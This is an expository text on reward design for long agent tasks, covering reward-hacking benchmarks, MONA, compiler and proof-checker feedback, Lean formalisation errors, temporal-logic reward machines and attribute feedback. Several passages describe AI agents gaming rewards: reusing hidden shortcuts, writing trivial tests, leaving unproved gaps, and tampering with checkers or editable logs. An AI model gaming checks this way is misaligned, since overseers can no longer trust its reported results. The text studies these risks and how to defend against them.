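Longer tasks seem to give agents more room for gaming. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, the 90th percentile of the reward-hacking gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and more capable models had smaller gaps. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found attempts at gaming in most of its audited software tasks, though none of the attempts earned a reward.

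These benchmarks vary task length, not the training horizon, so they cannot show that one-step training would help. A result from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) suggests a limit to such training. Three models played word games in series of ten, with a memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to find a hidden shortcut, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. The models learned this within a single run, without further training, so MONA may not prevent it, because MONA only changes what training rewards.

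A long task doesn't require training to optimise over many steps. An agent can work through 20 steps even if training never passes a reward from a later step back to an earlier one. Lindner describes ordinary preference tuning as "kind of MONA already", since it optimises one response at a time. Optimising this way looks unsuited to long tasks, but it also removes the incentive to prepare hacks in advance. One way to scale it is to improve the overseer's foresight, so that one-step training can teach longer plans. Optimising over more steps instead, as ETO does with outcome rewards, can find plans that no overseer would think of, including harmful ones.

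A higher reward on longer tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method scales, unless the agent could not influence the measure. In the programming experiment, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the agent's own tests but lower on the separate tests. Long optimisation was safe in Go because the rules decide the winner and no player can change them.

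## Feedback from solvers, compilers and proof checkers

Programming and formal proof, like Go, have rules that an agent cannot change. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. A proof checker rejects an argument with an invalid step. Feedback from such programs, called symbolic feedback, is more reliable than a rater's verdict and often includes the location of the error.

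Reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback (*RLSF*; Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of feedback into a training reward. The model writes an output and a symbolic tool checks it. The tool returns a certificate, which is evidence for its verdict, such as a proof or a list of compile errors. Training converts the certificate into a reward for every token instead of one number for the whole output. Certificates must be "poly-sized", meaning their length grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, so that a program can read them in reasonable time.

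### A program with one bad line

Suppose a user asks for a C++ program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the model misspells a variable on the third line. RLSF gives 0 to each token on a line with a compile error and 1 + r to every other token, where r is the share of tests that the program passes. This program doesn't compile, so it passes no tests and r is 0. Counting each word, number and symbol as one token, the rewards are:

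| Line | Tokens | Single score | Reward per token in RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int n, total = 0;` | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| `cin >> n;` | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| `for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) totl += i;` | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| `cout << total;` | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The single score penalises all 33 tokens equally, while RLSF penalises only the 18 on the faulty line. If the model corrects the spelling and the program passes every test, each token receives a reward of 2.

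The location the compiler reports can be too broad or on the wrong line. Here, only one of the 18 penalised tokens is wrong. If the model had misspelled the variable in the first line, the compiler would have reported an error on the third line, where the program first uses `total`, and training would have penalised a correct line. The compiler reports no location for logic errors. A program with `i < n` in place of `i <= n` compiles but gives wrong sums, so every token gets the same reward, as with an outcome reward.

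The chemistry version also cannot trace every error to particular tokens. Jha and colleagues write on the project's website that the program RDKit marks the tokens that make a molecule's written formula invalid. If the formula is valid but lacks a group of atoms that the user asked for, the penalty applies to the whole molecule, because no token corresponds to the missing group.

### What the five applications show

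Jha and colleagues applied RLSF to five tasks, with these reported gains:

| Task | Model | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning pseudo-code into C++ | CodeGemma, 2 billion parameters | programs that pass their tests | +31.4% over supervised fine-tuning, +17.0% over GPT-3.5 |
| Writing a molecule from a description | Galactica, 1.3 billion | exact matches | +5.5% over GPT-4 |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | Galactica, 1.3 billion | exact matches | +19.4% over GPT-4 |
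| Finding ingredients for a target molecule | Galactica, 1.3 billion | exact matches | +33.7% over GPT-4 |
| Game of 24 (reaching 24 from four numbers by arithmetic) | Llama 2, 7 billion | puzzles solved | +25% over traditional methods, +7% over GPT-3.5 |

The GPT models are 25 to 1,000 times larger by the paper's estimates, but they are general models with no training on the task, so beating them is little evidence about the form of the reward. It is more useful to compare RLSF with training on a single score from the same tool. In the programming task, the single score reflected only whether the program compiled, while RLSF's reward also included the share of tests passed. RLSF's reward was therefore both more informative and more detailed, and the result doesn't show how much each difference mattered. The Game of 24 is a cleaner comparison because both kinds of reward get their information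 from checking the arithmetic.

A stricter test would train one model on the token-level vector and another on that vector's average, which is 15/33, or 0.45, for the program above. Both rewards would then come from the same judgements and differ only in how detailed they are.

Other results suggest that neither accuracy nor detail in feedback is enough alone. Sakharova, Anand and Mezini (2025, *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs*) improved a reward model's training data with symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths without fixing its inputs. The new reward models estimated code quality much better than those of CodeRL, an earlier system, but the code-writing models trained with them only matched CodeRL's. When Liu and colleagues rewarded single tokens in iStar, the agent's WebShop score fell. However, those token rewards were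 learned estimates, unlike the errors a compiler reports.

### Formal proof as a long task

Among long tasks, symbolic feedback has worked best in formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A proof consists of small steps called tactics, each of which either proves the current goal or turns it into simpler goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Lean checks every tactic equally strictly, however long the proof is, whereas a tired human referee may miss a gap late in a long proof.

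An accepted step is valid, but it may not be useful. Suppose the agent knows that a ≤ c and b ≤ d, and has to prove that a + b ≤ c + d. It could reduce the goal to proving a ≤ d and b ≤ c. Lean accepts this step, because those two facts would be enough. But b ≤ c doesn't follow from what the agent knows (it is false when a = c = 1 and b = d = 3), so the agent can't finish the proof from there.

Rejecting invalid steps immediately still helps a lot. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would need about 38,000 full attempts, on average, to complete a 100-step task without an error. If it could detect and retry each wrong step immediately, it would need only about 111 single-step tries. Proof search in Lean falls between these figures, because Lean rejects invalid steps but the agent has to discover for itself which valid steps are useless.

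AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had mastered chess and Go. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training:

1. A version of the Gemini model translates about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean.
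2. AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps, trying to prove or disprove each statement.
3. Each verified proof reinforces the language model, which can then solve harder problems.

AlphaProof searches step by step, but its reward comes from complete proofs, so its success is stronger evidence for the value of correct feedback than for the value of detailed feedback. Training also doesn't need accurate translations. A mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise, and if the resulting statement is false, the system can learn from disproving it.

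At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. During the contest, AlphaProof trained on variations of the problems that it generated itself. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

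By late 2026, this no longer required a specialised system. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public proof service, reports that an open model with no task-specific training proved 670 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench and completed 850 of 866 program-verification tasks.

Lean's feedback also helps without further training. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built an elaborate agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. A basic agent that reads Lean's error messages and revises its proof solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones.

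Their failed attempts show why partial credit is risky even here. Lean allows the placeholder `sorry` for an unproved part of a proof. The agent often restated the theorem as a helper lemma and left that lemma unproved, which kept the whole difficulty of the problem in one gap. If training rewarded the share of lemmas proved, an agent could earn 90% of the reward by proving nine trivial lemmas and skipping a tenth that was as hard as the original problem.

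The checker also needs protection from the agent, which could add a convenient axiom, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or tamper with the software. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) therefore compiles and checks proofs in separate containers that the agent cannot reach. The benchmark consists of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, and the best model tested on the full set resolved 147 of them. A second checker gave different results for a few proofs, for a total of 144.

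### Correct code for the wrong request

Jha and colleagues present RLSF as a way to align models with the constraints of a domain, which is a narrower goal than conveying what a person wants. In their programming task, code counts as correct if it passes the tests, so the reward can only be as good as the tests. In the MONA experiment, an agent tested its sorting program on a list that was already sorted, so the program could pass without sorting anything.

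Tests written in good faith can also miss what the user meant. Suppose the workshop's organiser asks for a program that sends a payment reminder to everyone who has not paid. The program compiles and passes tests that check that only people who have not paid receive an email. But the speakers attend free, so they have no payment on record and the program sends them all reminders. A formal proof would make it more certain that the program does what the organiser asked for, but it would not catch this mistake, because the request did not exclude the speakers.

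A compiler cannot detect this mistake because the request leaves out the exception for speakers. A person comparing two draft mailing lists might notice the speakers' names and prefer the list without them. That preference would reflect something the organiser wanted but didn't write down, though it would not explain the rule. Symbolic feedback, by contrast, enforces a stated rule exactly and adds nothing to it.

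### Proofs of mistranslated statements

Mathematics has this difficulty too, even though its statements are precise, because most problems are written in ordinary language and a checker works only on the formal version.

Erdős problem 125 concerns the density of a certain set of whole numbers, meaning the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. The natural density exists only if that share settles on a single value. If the share keeps rising and falling, the set still has a lower density, which is roughly the lowest level the share keeps returning to. The original wording was only "density", and the agent built by Tsoukalas and colleagues found a proof that used natural density. The wording then changed to "lower density", and the agent solved that version too.

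In another case, the agent solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but only for real-valued functions. Green explained that the intended problem concerned complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked. In both cases Lean had checked the proof correctly, but people had to notice that it proved the wrong statement.

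Machine-checked results about less famous problems may get less scrutiny. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a discussion Adamczewski started in August 2026, a reader said that one disproof in the benchmark was "certainly false" because it confused two integer sequences. Adamczewski agreed that people should check such claims by hand and noted that an AI had translated the conjectures.

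### How often translation fails

The best measurements come from miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems stated in both ordinary language and Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the two versions differed for more than half of the problems. Many of the Lean statements were easier, for instance because they added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as stated.

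They also had people check the output of two translation models, which had up to 128 tries per problem. Translations of the test problems were judged correct at these rates:

| Translator | Automated judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Herald | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The automated judge translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language and asks a language model whether the result matches the original. It missed most of Herald's errors. Training a translator on this judge's verdicts would therefore reward many wrong translations, all of which Lean had accepted as well-formed.

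Ospanov and colleagues then connected translators to provers and compared each finished proof with the original contest problem. These results use the Kimina translator:

| Prover | Problem set | Lean accepts a proof | Accepted and not excessively simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina, 7 billion parameters | original | 60.2% | 35.2% |
| Kimina, 7 billion parameters | corrected | 62.3% | 58.6% |
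| Goedel-V2, 7 billion parameters | original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Goedel-V2, 7 billion parameters | corrected | 74.2% | 69.7% |

On the original set, more than a third of the accepted proofs were for statements much easier than the contest problem. Correcting the problem set removed most of this gap, which suggests that the way the benchmark stated the problems caused much of it. Some of a problem's meaning can therefore be lost before translation begins.

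Typical translation mistakes are small. Two Lean experts examined 100 machine-written statements for *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) and found, for example, "if and only if" claims translated in only one direction. Whole proofs are harder to translate than single statements. In *ProofFlow* (2025), the best configuration translated 53.3% of proof steps without error, and most failures were well-formed code with the wrong meaning. Current translators probably make fewer mistakes than these 2025 models. For example, Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review the 44 sequence conjectures that their agent proved, and found no mistranslations.

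Even a low rate of mistranslation can matter, because a mistranslated statement is often easier to settle than the original. Suppose 5% of a set of conjectures are mistranslated, and a prover settles 80% of those but only 30% of the faithful ones. Mistranslations then make up about 12% of its results. More searching doesn't remove them, and a developer who counts verified proofs will overestimate the system most where the translations are worst.

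Some checks on meaning can be automated. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues had to prove that the formal definition gave the first few terms of the published sequence. This catches a wrong definition, but not a wrong claim about a correctly defined sequence, such as "always" in place of "infinitely often". *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a fuller check, used in a project to translate a textbook into Lean. Reviewers in the project compare each formal statement with the original text. They count a faithful statement as progress even if it has no proof, and they undo an unfaithful one even if it has a proof that Lean accepts.

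## Goals written in temporal logic and as reward machines

Some rules for agents are almost as exact as the rules of a programming language. "Book a room before inviting anyone" is one of them, and a program can check it if someone first writes it in a formal language. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from 1977 and originally served to verify computer systems, is the usual choice. Its formulas combine symbols, each of which is true or false at every step, with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and a few operators for time:

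- X a: a is true at the next step
- F a: a is true eventually
- G a: a is always true
- a U b: a stays true until b becomes true, and b does become true at some point

Three rules for the workshop then fit on one line:

(¬invited U room) ∧ F invited ∧ G ¬overspent

Here `room` is true at the step when a booking is confirmed, `invited` at any step when an invitation goes out, and `overspent` whenever total payments exceed the budget. So the agent must send no invitations until it has a room, eventually invite people, and never overspend.

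Standard LTL describes sequences that never end. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) builds on LTLf, a version for finite sequences, which suits a task of 20 steps. In LTLf, "eventually" means by the last step and "always" means up to the last step. While the task is running, some parts of the formula are still undecided. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) therefore labels each part true, false or open. Once the agent has booked a room without having invited anyone, the first part is true and stays true. The second stays open until an invitation goes out, and the third can become false at any step.

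### From a formula to a machine

To train an agent on a formula, developers usually convert it into a finite automaton, which is a small set of states with rules for moving between them. A reward machine is an automaton that also gives rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. After each step, a labelling function works out which symbols are true, and the machine changes state and gives a reward accordingly. A machine for the workshop could look like this:

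| Current state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | room | Room booked | +0.3 |
| Start | invited, overspent or task ends | Failed | 0 |
| Room booked | invited | Invited | +0.3 |
| Room booked | overspent or task ends | Failed | −0.3 |
| Invited | overspent | Failed | −0.6 |
| Invited | task ends | Succeeded | +0.4 |

Anything else leaves the state unchanged with a reward of 0, and overspending takes priority if two things happen at once.

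The formula itself only justifies a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The smaller rewards come from giving each state a potential: 0 for Start, 0.3 for Room booked, 0.6 for Invited and 0 for the two final states. Each move earns the change in potential, and success earns 1 on top. The changes cancel over a whole attempt, as in the telescoping argument, so the total is still 1 or 0 and the best policy stays the same. Two attempts then go as follows:

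| Step | Good attempt | State and reward | Bad attempt | State and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | books a room | Room booked, +0.3 | books a room | Room booked, +0.3 |
| 4 | invites speakers | Invited, +0.3 | invites speakers | Invited, +0.3 |
| 15 | orders an affordable lunch | Invited, 0 | orders a lunch that breaks the budget | Failed, −0.6 |
| 20 | finishes | Succeeded, +0.4 | finishes | Failed, 0 |
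| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

The machine gives the second attempt a penalty at step 15, where the agent made the mistake, whereas a single verdict at the end would show only that the attempt failed. If an agent sends invitations at step 4 but doesn't book a room until step 6, the machine enters the Failed state at step 4, and the agent loses the full point even if the attendees enjoy the event.

The machine's state also serves as memory. Whether an invitation at step 7 is acceptable depends on what happened earlier, so a reward based only on the current action will sometimes be wrong. Making the reward also depend on the machine's state can fix this, and ordinary reinforcement learning then works again. A language agent that keeps its full history already has this information, but it has to find the relevant part in a long transcript, whereas the machine reduces the history to one of five states.

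A reward machine can only encode what its author knows. In the all-or-nothing chain of 20 choices, a machine could score every choice and make the task easy to learn, but its author would need to know the right sequence in advance.

The agent has no symbol it can check in time for whether attendees will want to return. The feedback forms arrive after the event, and the agent's log at step 15 doesn't contain the answer. A developer could substitute something checkable, such as a minimum price for lunch, but training would then reward expensive lunches. Without a substitute, the formula gives a dull workshop and a delightful one the same value, so a human has to judge which is better.

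### Experiments with hand-written machines

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) let the agent see the machine's rules and use them to learn faster. One of their methods, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), uses each step the agent takes to learn about every state of the machine. Suppose an agent has to bring coffee to an office but arrives without any. CRM works out what the machine would have done if the agent had been carrying coffee, so the agent still learns the way to the office. A second, hierarchical method (HRM) learns a separate skill for each move between the machine's states.

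They tested both methods on Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints that had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps per attempt and HRM about six. Without either method, the same learning algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps, even though it also had access to the machine's state. The memory provided by that state was therefore not enough on its own.

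HRM did worse than CRM because it learned to reach each point as fast as possible and then ran past it, while CRM learned to slow down before turning. HRM did better on a second task, a straight run through a series of points with a reward only at the last. It finished in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and sometimes finished in 120. Splitting a task into sub-goals therefore helps most when finishing each one quickly is also good for the rest of the task. This is often not true of the workshop, where the room that is quickest to book may have no windows.

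Toro Icarte and colleagues also computed potentials automatically from the reward machine, which helped in most of their gridworld tests but not in the continuous ones. In the coffee task, an agent that failed by breaking a decoration received an immediate bonus of 0.9 or 1.0, because all final states must have the same potential. This bonus is misleading when it arrives, but it doesn't change the best policy, because every completed attempt collects the same discounted total in bonuses.

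### Machines written by language models

Writing reward machines takes expertise, which has limited their use. Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write them from a plain description of the task and a picture of the environment. The model produced the machine, Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up the blue key". A second model criticised the drafts over several rounds, and a person could intervene. During training, the agent received a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so when a similar instruction appeared in another task, it could reuse what it had learned.

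On three long puzzles with keys, doors and obstacles, the agent with a reward machine earned nearly the maximum reward, while agents without one made no progress. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. It consistently learned the whole sequence with the reward machine, but the same algorithm made very little progress without it. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

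People had to correct the machines for some of the environments:

- In one key puzzle, the draft had no rule for an agent that picks up the key and then drops it.
- In another, the rewards were too rare, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms.
- In the robot tasks, the sizes of the rewards led the robot to grasp an object without moving it to its destination.

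Only the first of these is an error about what the task requires, and the workshop formula contains a similar one. An agent that books a room, invites the speakers and then cancels the room to save money still satisfies the formula, because the first part stays true once any booking has been made. Adding a fourth part, F G held, where `held` means that a booking is in force, would fix this by requiring a valid booking at the end.

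The other two corrections concern how easily an agent can learn from a reward machine. Castanyer and colleagues argue that their rewards preserve the best policy if no loop of states earns a positive total and the final reward is larger than anything an unfinished attempt can collect. These conditions are not enough when outcomes depend on chance. If success earns 1, a plan that always succeeds but collects nothing on the way earns 1, while a plan that collects 0.2 on the way and succeeds 95% of the time earns 1.15 on average. Rewards based on potentials avoid this problem because they cancel out over each attempt.

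The researchers also had several open models write reward machines for 1,000 small tasks. Another language model judged the machines and found fewer errors in those written by larger models. Nobody corrected the machines. The automated judge in the miniF2F study missed most of one translator's errors, so people need to check such scores.

### Reading symbols from images

The labelling code in ARM-FM reads the environment's internal data, which a robot with only a camera can't access. Such a robot also needs grounding, the step from raw observations to symbols. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, used Gemma-4-31B, a model that handles both text and images, to write the reward machines and to decide which symbols hold in each image. In 114 of 120 trials, the machine it wrote was equivalent to an expert's, and the other six were malformed. But the instructions, such as "Go to a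 red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", were already close to formal, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle "organise a good workshop".

For the training experiments, Parac and colleagues used the experts' machines, so the results below test the reading of images and not the writing of machines. The comparison methods either imitated the example data or had the model judge progress or success on the whole task. Success rates, in percent over five training runs, were:

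| Task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | Same machine, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit six objects in an order set by colour | 0 | 98 | 99 |
| Open a drawer and a window | 73 | 98 | 98 |
| Close both and lock them | 10 | 53 | 97 |
| Put a cube in the drawer and open the window | 2 | 73 | 72 |
| Pick up three balls in order and never a box | 18 | 56 | 58 |
| Pick up a ball, a box, then another ball | 44 | 93 | 93 |

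Asking simple questions about single images and leaving the order of events to the reward machine worked much better than asking about the whole task. Grounding errors mattered greatly only in the task that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window. In the task with three balls, success stayed below 60% even with true labels, so something other than grounding errors caused most of those failures.

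Small labelling errors can do a lot of damage over a long task. Suppose a detector for `overspent` gives a false alarm at 2% of steps. Over 20 steps, a third of the attempts that stay within budget will contain at least one false alarm, which moves the machine to Failed permanently. RM-VLM therefore keeps a probability for each state. If overspending occurs at 1% of steps and the detector catches 95% of cases, an alarm has a 32% chance of being correct, so it moves only about that share of the probability to Failed.

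With this correction and knowledge of what is physically possible, the success rate was 98% for opening the drawer and window and 53% for closing and locking them. When the machine treated every label as correct, the rates were 59% and 16%. The method needs an estimate of how often each label is wrong, which Parac and colleagues obtained from trajectories with known labels.

Grounding is much easier for an agent that books rooms through software, because the bank and the booking system keep records. Those records need the same protection as a proof checker. If the labelling function reads a log that the agent can edit, the agent can satisfy the formula by changing the log.

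### Sparse reward and richer logics

Without extra rewards along the way, a formula gives the same kind of signal as an outcome reward. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, replace true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "eventually" takes the highest value so far, and "always" takes the lowest. They compared these graded rewards with true-or-false rewards and with the handwritten rewards that came with each environment. Average task completion during training, in percent, included:

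| Environment | True-or-false | Graded | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 4.8 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| Mountain Car (driving up a steep hill) | 37.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Frozen Lake (crossing ice with holes) | 62.2 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| Conveyor Belt (a safety gridworld) | 27.1 | 28.7 | 61.0 |

Graded rewards beat true-or-false rewards in 11 of the 12 environments, but handwritten rewards beat graded ones in nine. Some handwritten rewards used information the agent could not observe, which the researchers excluded from their formulas.

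Grading can also change what a goal means. Under the original formula, any spending within the budget is equally acceptable. If a developer instead grades "not overspent" by the share of the budget that remains, an agent that sensibly spends 80% of the money scores 0.2 on that part. Because "and" takes the lowest value, the whole workshop scores at most 0.2, and the agent can raise this limit by spending less.

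Olivieri and colleagues let symbols be formulas about numbers and data, such as "the room holds at least 60 people and costs less than £900". A general solver checks these formulas, so nobody has to write a separate detector for each condition. The formulas also make it easier to use hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating it as a success at a goal it did reach. For example, an agent that spent £2,300 on a £2,000 budget has shown how to organise a workshop for £2,300. Combining hindsight experience replay with CRM gave better results than CRM alone on continuous control tasks with complex goals.

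Signal temporal logic adds time limits and a measure of how narrowly a condition holds. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use short formulas in this logic to trigger a reward machine's transitions and to detect when an agent is stuck in an unproductive pattern and end the attempt. They keep the machine separate from the logic because converting a whole formula tends to produce a large, unreadable automaton. If the workshop required ten bookings in any order, the formula would have ten short parts, but an automaton would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record which bookings were complete. Brindise and colleagues avoid this by tracking each part of the formula separately, though they have not yet tested the idea in training.

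The reward machine can also be learned. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, trained a network to learn the symbols and the automaton together from observations and rewards. On small navigation tasks, it generally did better than recurrent networks, which have a learned memory without this structure. The advantage was clearest when the agent had to avoid certain objects, probably because each violation brought an immediate penalty. The experiments assumed a known number of symbols. Someone must also supply the rewards, so the machine can learn only rules that those rewards reflect.

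### Goals that finite data cannot guarantee

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that some goals cannot be learned with a guarantee, even with a perfect formula and perfect labels. The guarantee is that, after a finite number of interactions with an unknown environment, the agent will very probably have a nearly optimal policy. Such a guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps, which rules out "eventually" and "always" without a deadline.

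Their proof uses two environments that an agent can hardly tell apart. Imagine that the workshop agent can ask for a hall by writing to one of two offices. Each day, the right office grants the request with probability p, and the wrong office issues a permanent refusal with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. With unlimited time, an agent that always writes to the right office will get the hall with certainty, and one that always writes to the wrong office never will. Until the agent has seen a reply, it can only guess which is which. The probability of seeing one in N attempts is

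1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If an event has a probability p of one in a million on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 attempts is about 0.1%. More attempts raise that chance, but for any number fixed in advance, a small enough p makes the event unlikely to occur. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can't guarantee a good policy after any fixed number of attempts.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent has only 20 days, even the best policy gets the hall with a probability of at most 0.00002, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by no more than that. The workshop formula over 20 steps is therefore learnable, which is a strong reason to use LTLf. Knowing a minimum for p also helps. If p is at least 1%, about 460 attempts give a 99% chance of seeing a reply.

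Many training methods for goals without a deadline replace the formula with an approximate reward. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that in several of these methods the approximation is exact only at limiting values of certain settings, which no training run can reach. These methods can still work well in practice, but they lack the guarantee. The guarantee for finite formulas is also modest, because the number of interactions needed may grow with the deadline.

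### Goals that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine whether a Markov reward can express a given task at all. Such a reward depends only on the current situation and action (and possibly the next situation), as in a standard Markov decision process. They consider tasks given as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of trajectories, and prove that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also provide efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

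Preference comparisons between whole attempts rank trajectories, so the result applies to them. Suppose the situation does not record what the agent has already done, and a rater prefers "book, then invite" to "invite, then book". If booking always earns one reward and inviting always earns another, both orders have the same undiscounted total, so no choice of rewards fits the preference. A reward machine solves this by recording whether the booking has happened.

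*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal under a Markovian reward, then both actions must be optimal in every situation, and so is any mixture of them. A machine that records the first direction would again solve the problem.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a place. In a task of 20 steps, this limit mainly affects how many states the machine needs, and the labelling function can often do the counting instead. In the workshop, the machine never adds up payments, because the symbol `overspent` already contains the result.

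Extra memory doesn't help with goals about probabilities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. Suppose the organiser wants every applicant to have an equal chance at the workshop's one free speaking slot. Any one choice of speaker could have come from a fair draw, so neither a formula nor a reward machine can detect favouritism from one attempt. A rater comparing two attempts can't either, and would need to see how the agent chooses speakers across many workshops.

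## Feedback about named attributes and concepts

People can often name what they want from an agent but not define it. The owner of a household robot may want it to walk more softly at night but would struggle to write softness as a formula. The owner could eventually convey this by comparing clips of the robot, but no single comparison shows whether they chose a clip for its softness, speed or posture. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2023) therefore lets people ask for more or less of a named attribute.

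### Learning what "softer" means

The developer first picks some attributes, such as softness of movement and step size, and ranks a set of clips by each one. A network learns a score for each attribute from these rankings, using the Bradley–Terry formula with "softer" in place of "better":

P(clip 1 is softer than clip 2) = σ( ζ(clip 1) − ζ(clip 2) )

Here ζ is the softness score of a clip, which is the sum of the scores the network gives to each moment in it.

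A second network learns a reward for any requested combination of scores, without further human labels. A program picks three clips and treats the first as the target. It then labels whichever of the other two has scores closer to the target's as the preferred clip.

The user then searches for the right setting. If softness scores run from 0 to 16, the robot first shows a walk that scores 8. The user asks for a softer walk and sees one that scores 12, then asks for a less soft one and sees a 10. Each answer halves the remaining range. Like a comparison, each answer carries at most one bit, but here the bit refers to a known scale.

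Guan and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with 20 target behaviours each. An attempt succeeded if it came close enough to the target, with a tolerance that divided each attribute into roughly five to ten levels. The comparison method could use up to 500 judgements per target. Averages cover successful attempts only:

| Task | Attribute feedback: success | Judgements | Comparisons: success | Judgements |
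|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Moving an arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Moving like a snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | – |
| Walking | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

A second version skips the scores and learns to make small edits to the current behaviour. It can handle any number of attributes, but it succeeded less often (55% to 95%) and took 5 to 12 judgements.

These counts leave out the developer's work. Guan and colleagues estimate that learning two attributes takes about 200 clips and the orderings among them. Fully ordering 200 clips would take people about 1,250 pairwise comparisons per attribute. On the walking task, the method would then save effort only after about 30 users, although a partial ordering might be enough to learn the attributes. In *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a later system of this kind, 2,000 labels worked nearly as well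 as 10,000 on a hopping robot with two attributes, while 500 labels reduced performance by 16%.

The users were also simulated by a program, which used the speed at which the feet moved and landed as a proxy for softness. The search makes no allowance for the mistakes real people make. If a person misjudges 5% of clips, about 19% of four-answer searches will at some point discard the half of the range that contains the target.

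The method worked least well near the extremes, such as very soft walking. In one case, raising the requested step size from 18.51 to 18.62 did not produce a longer step, and the search got stuck. Guan and colleagues found that the attribute scores were still accurate there, so they blame the second network, which has to learn a different ordering of clips for every possible target.

### Reasons and silence

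*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the comparison but also asks for the reasons behind it. A person chooses between two options, says which one is better on each feature, and describes the features that decided the choice. The method assumes that any feature the person leaves out did not matter. It then creates extra training pairs by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the person's choice the same.

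Suppose the workshop's organiser compares two halls. Hall A is bright, central and expensive, and hall B is dim, remote and cheap. Let b, c and e be the values the organiser places on a hall being bright, central and expensive, each a whole number from −2 to 2. There are 125 possible combinations. If the organiser prefers hall A, then b + c + e must be positive, which leaves 53. If the organiser adds "because of the light", the method can swap the location, the price or both:

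| Pair | What the verdict implies |
|---|---|
| Original halls | b + c + e > 0 |
| Locations swapped | b − c + e > 0 |
| Prices swapped | b + c − e > 0 |
| Both swapped | b − c − e > 0 |

Together these conditions mean that b is greater than |c| + |e|, which only six combinations satisfy. Without the reason, the organiser would have to judge three more pairs of halls to rule out as many combinations.

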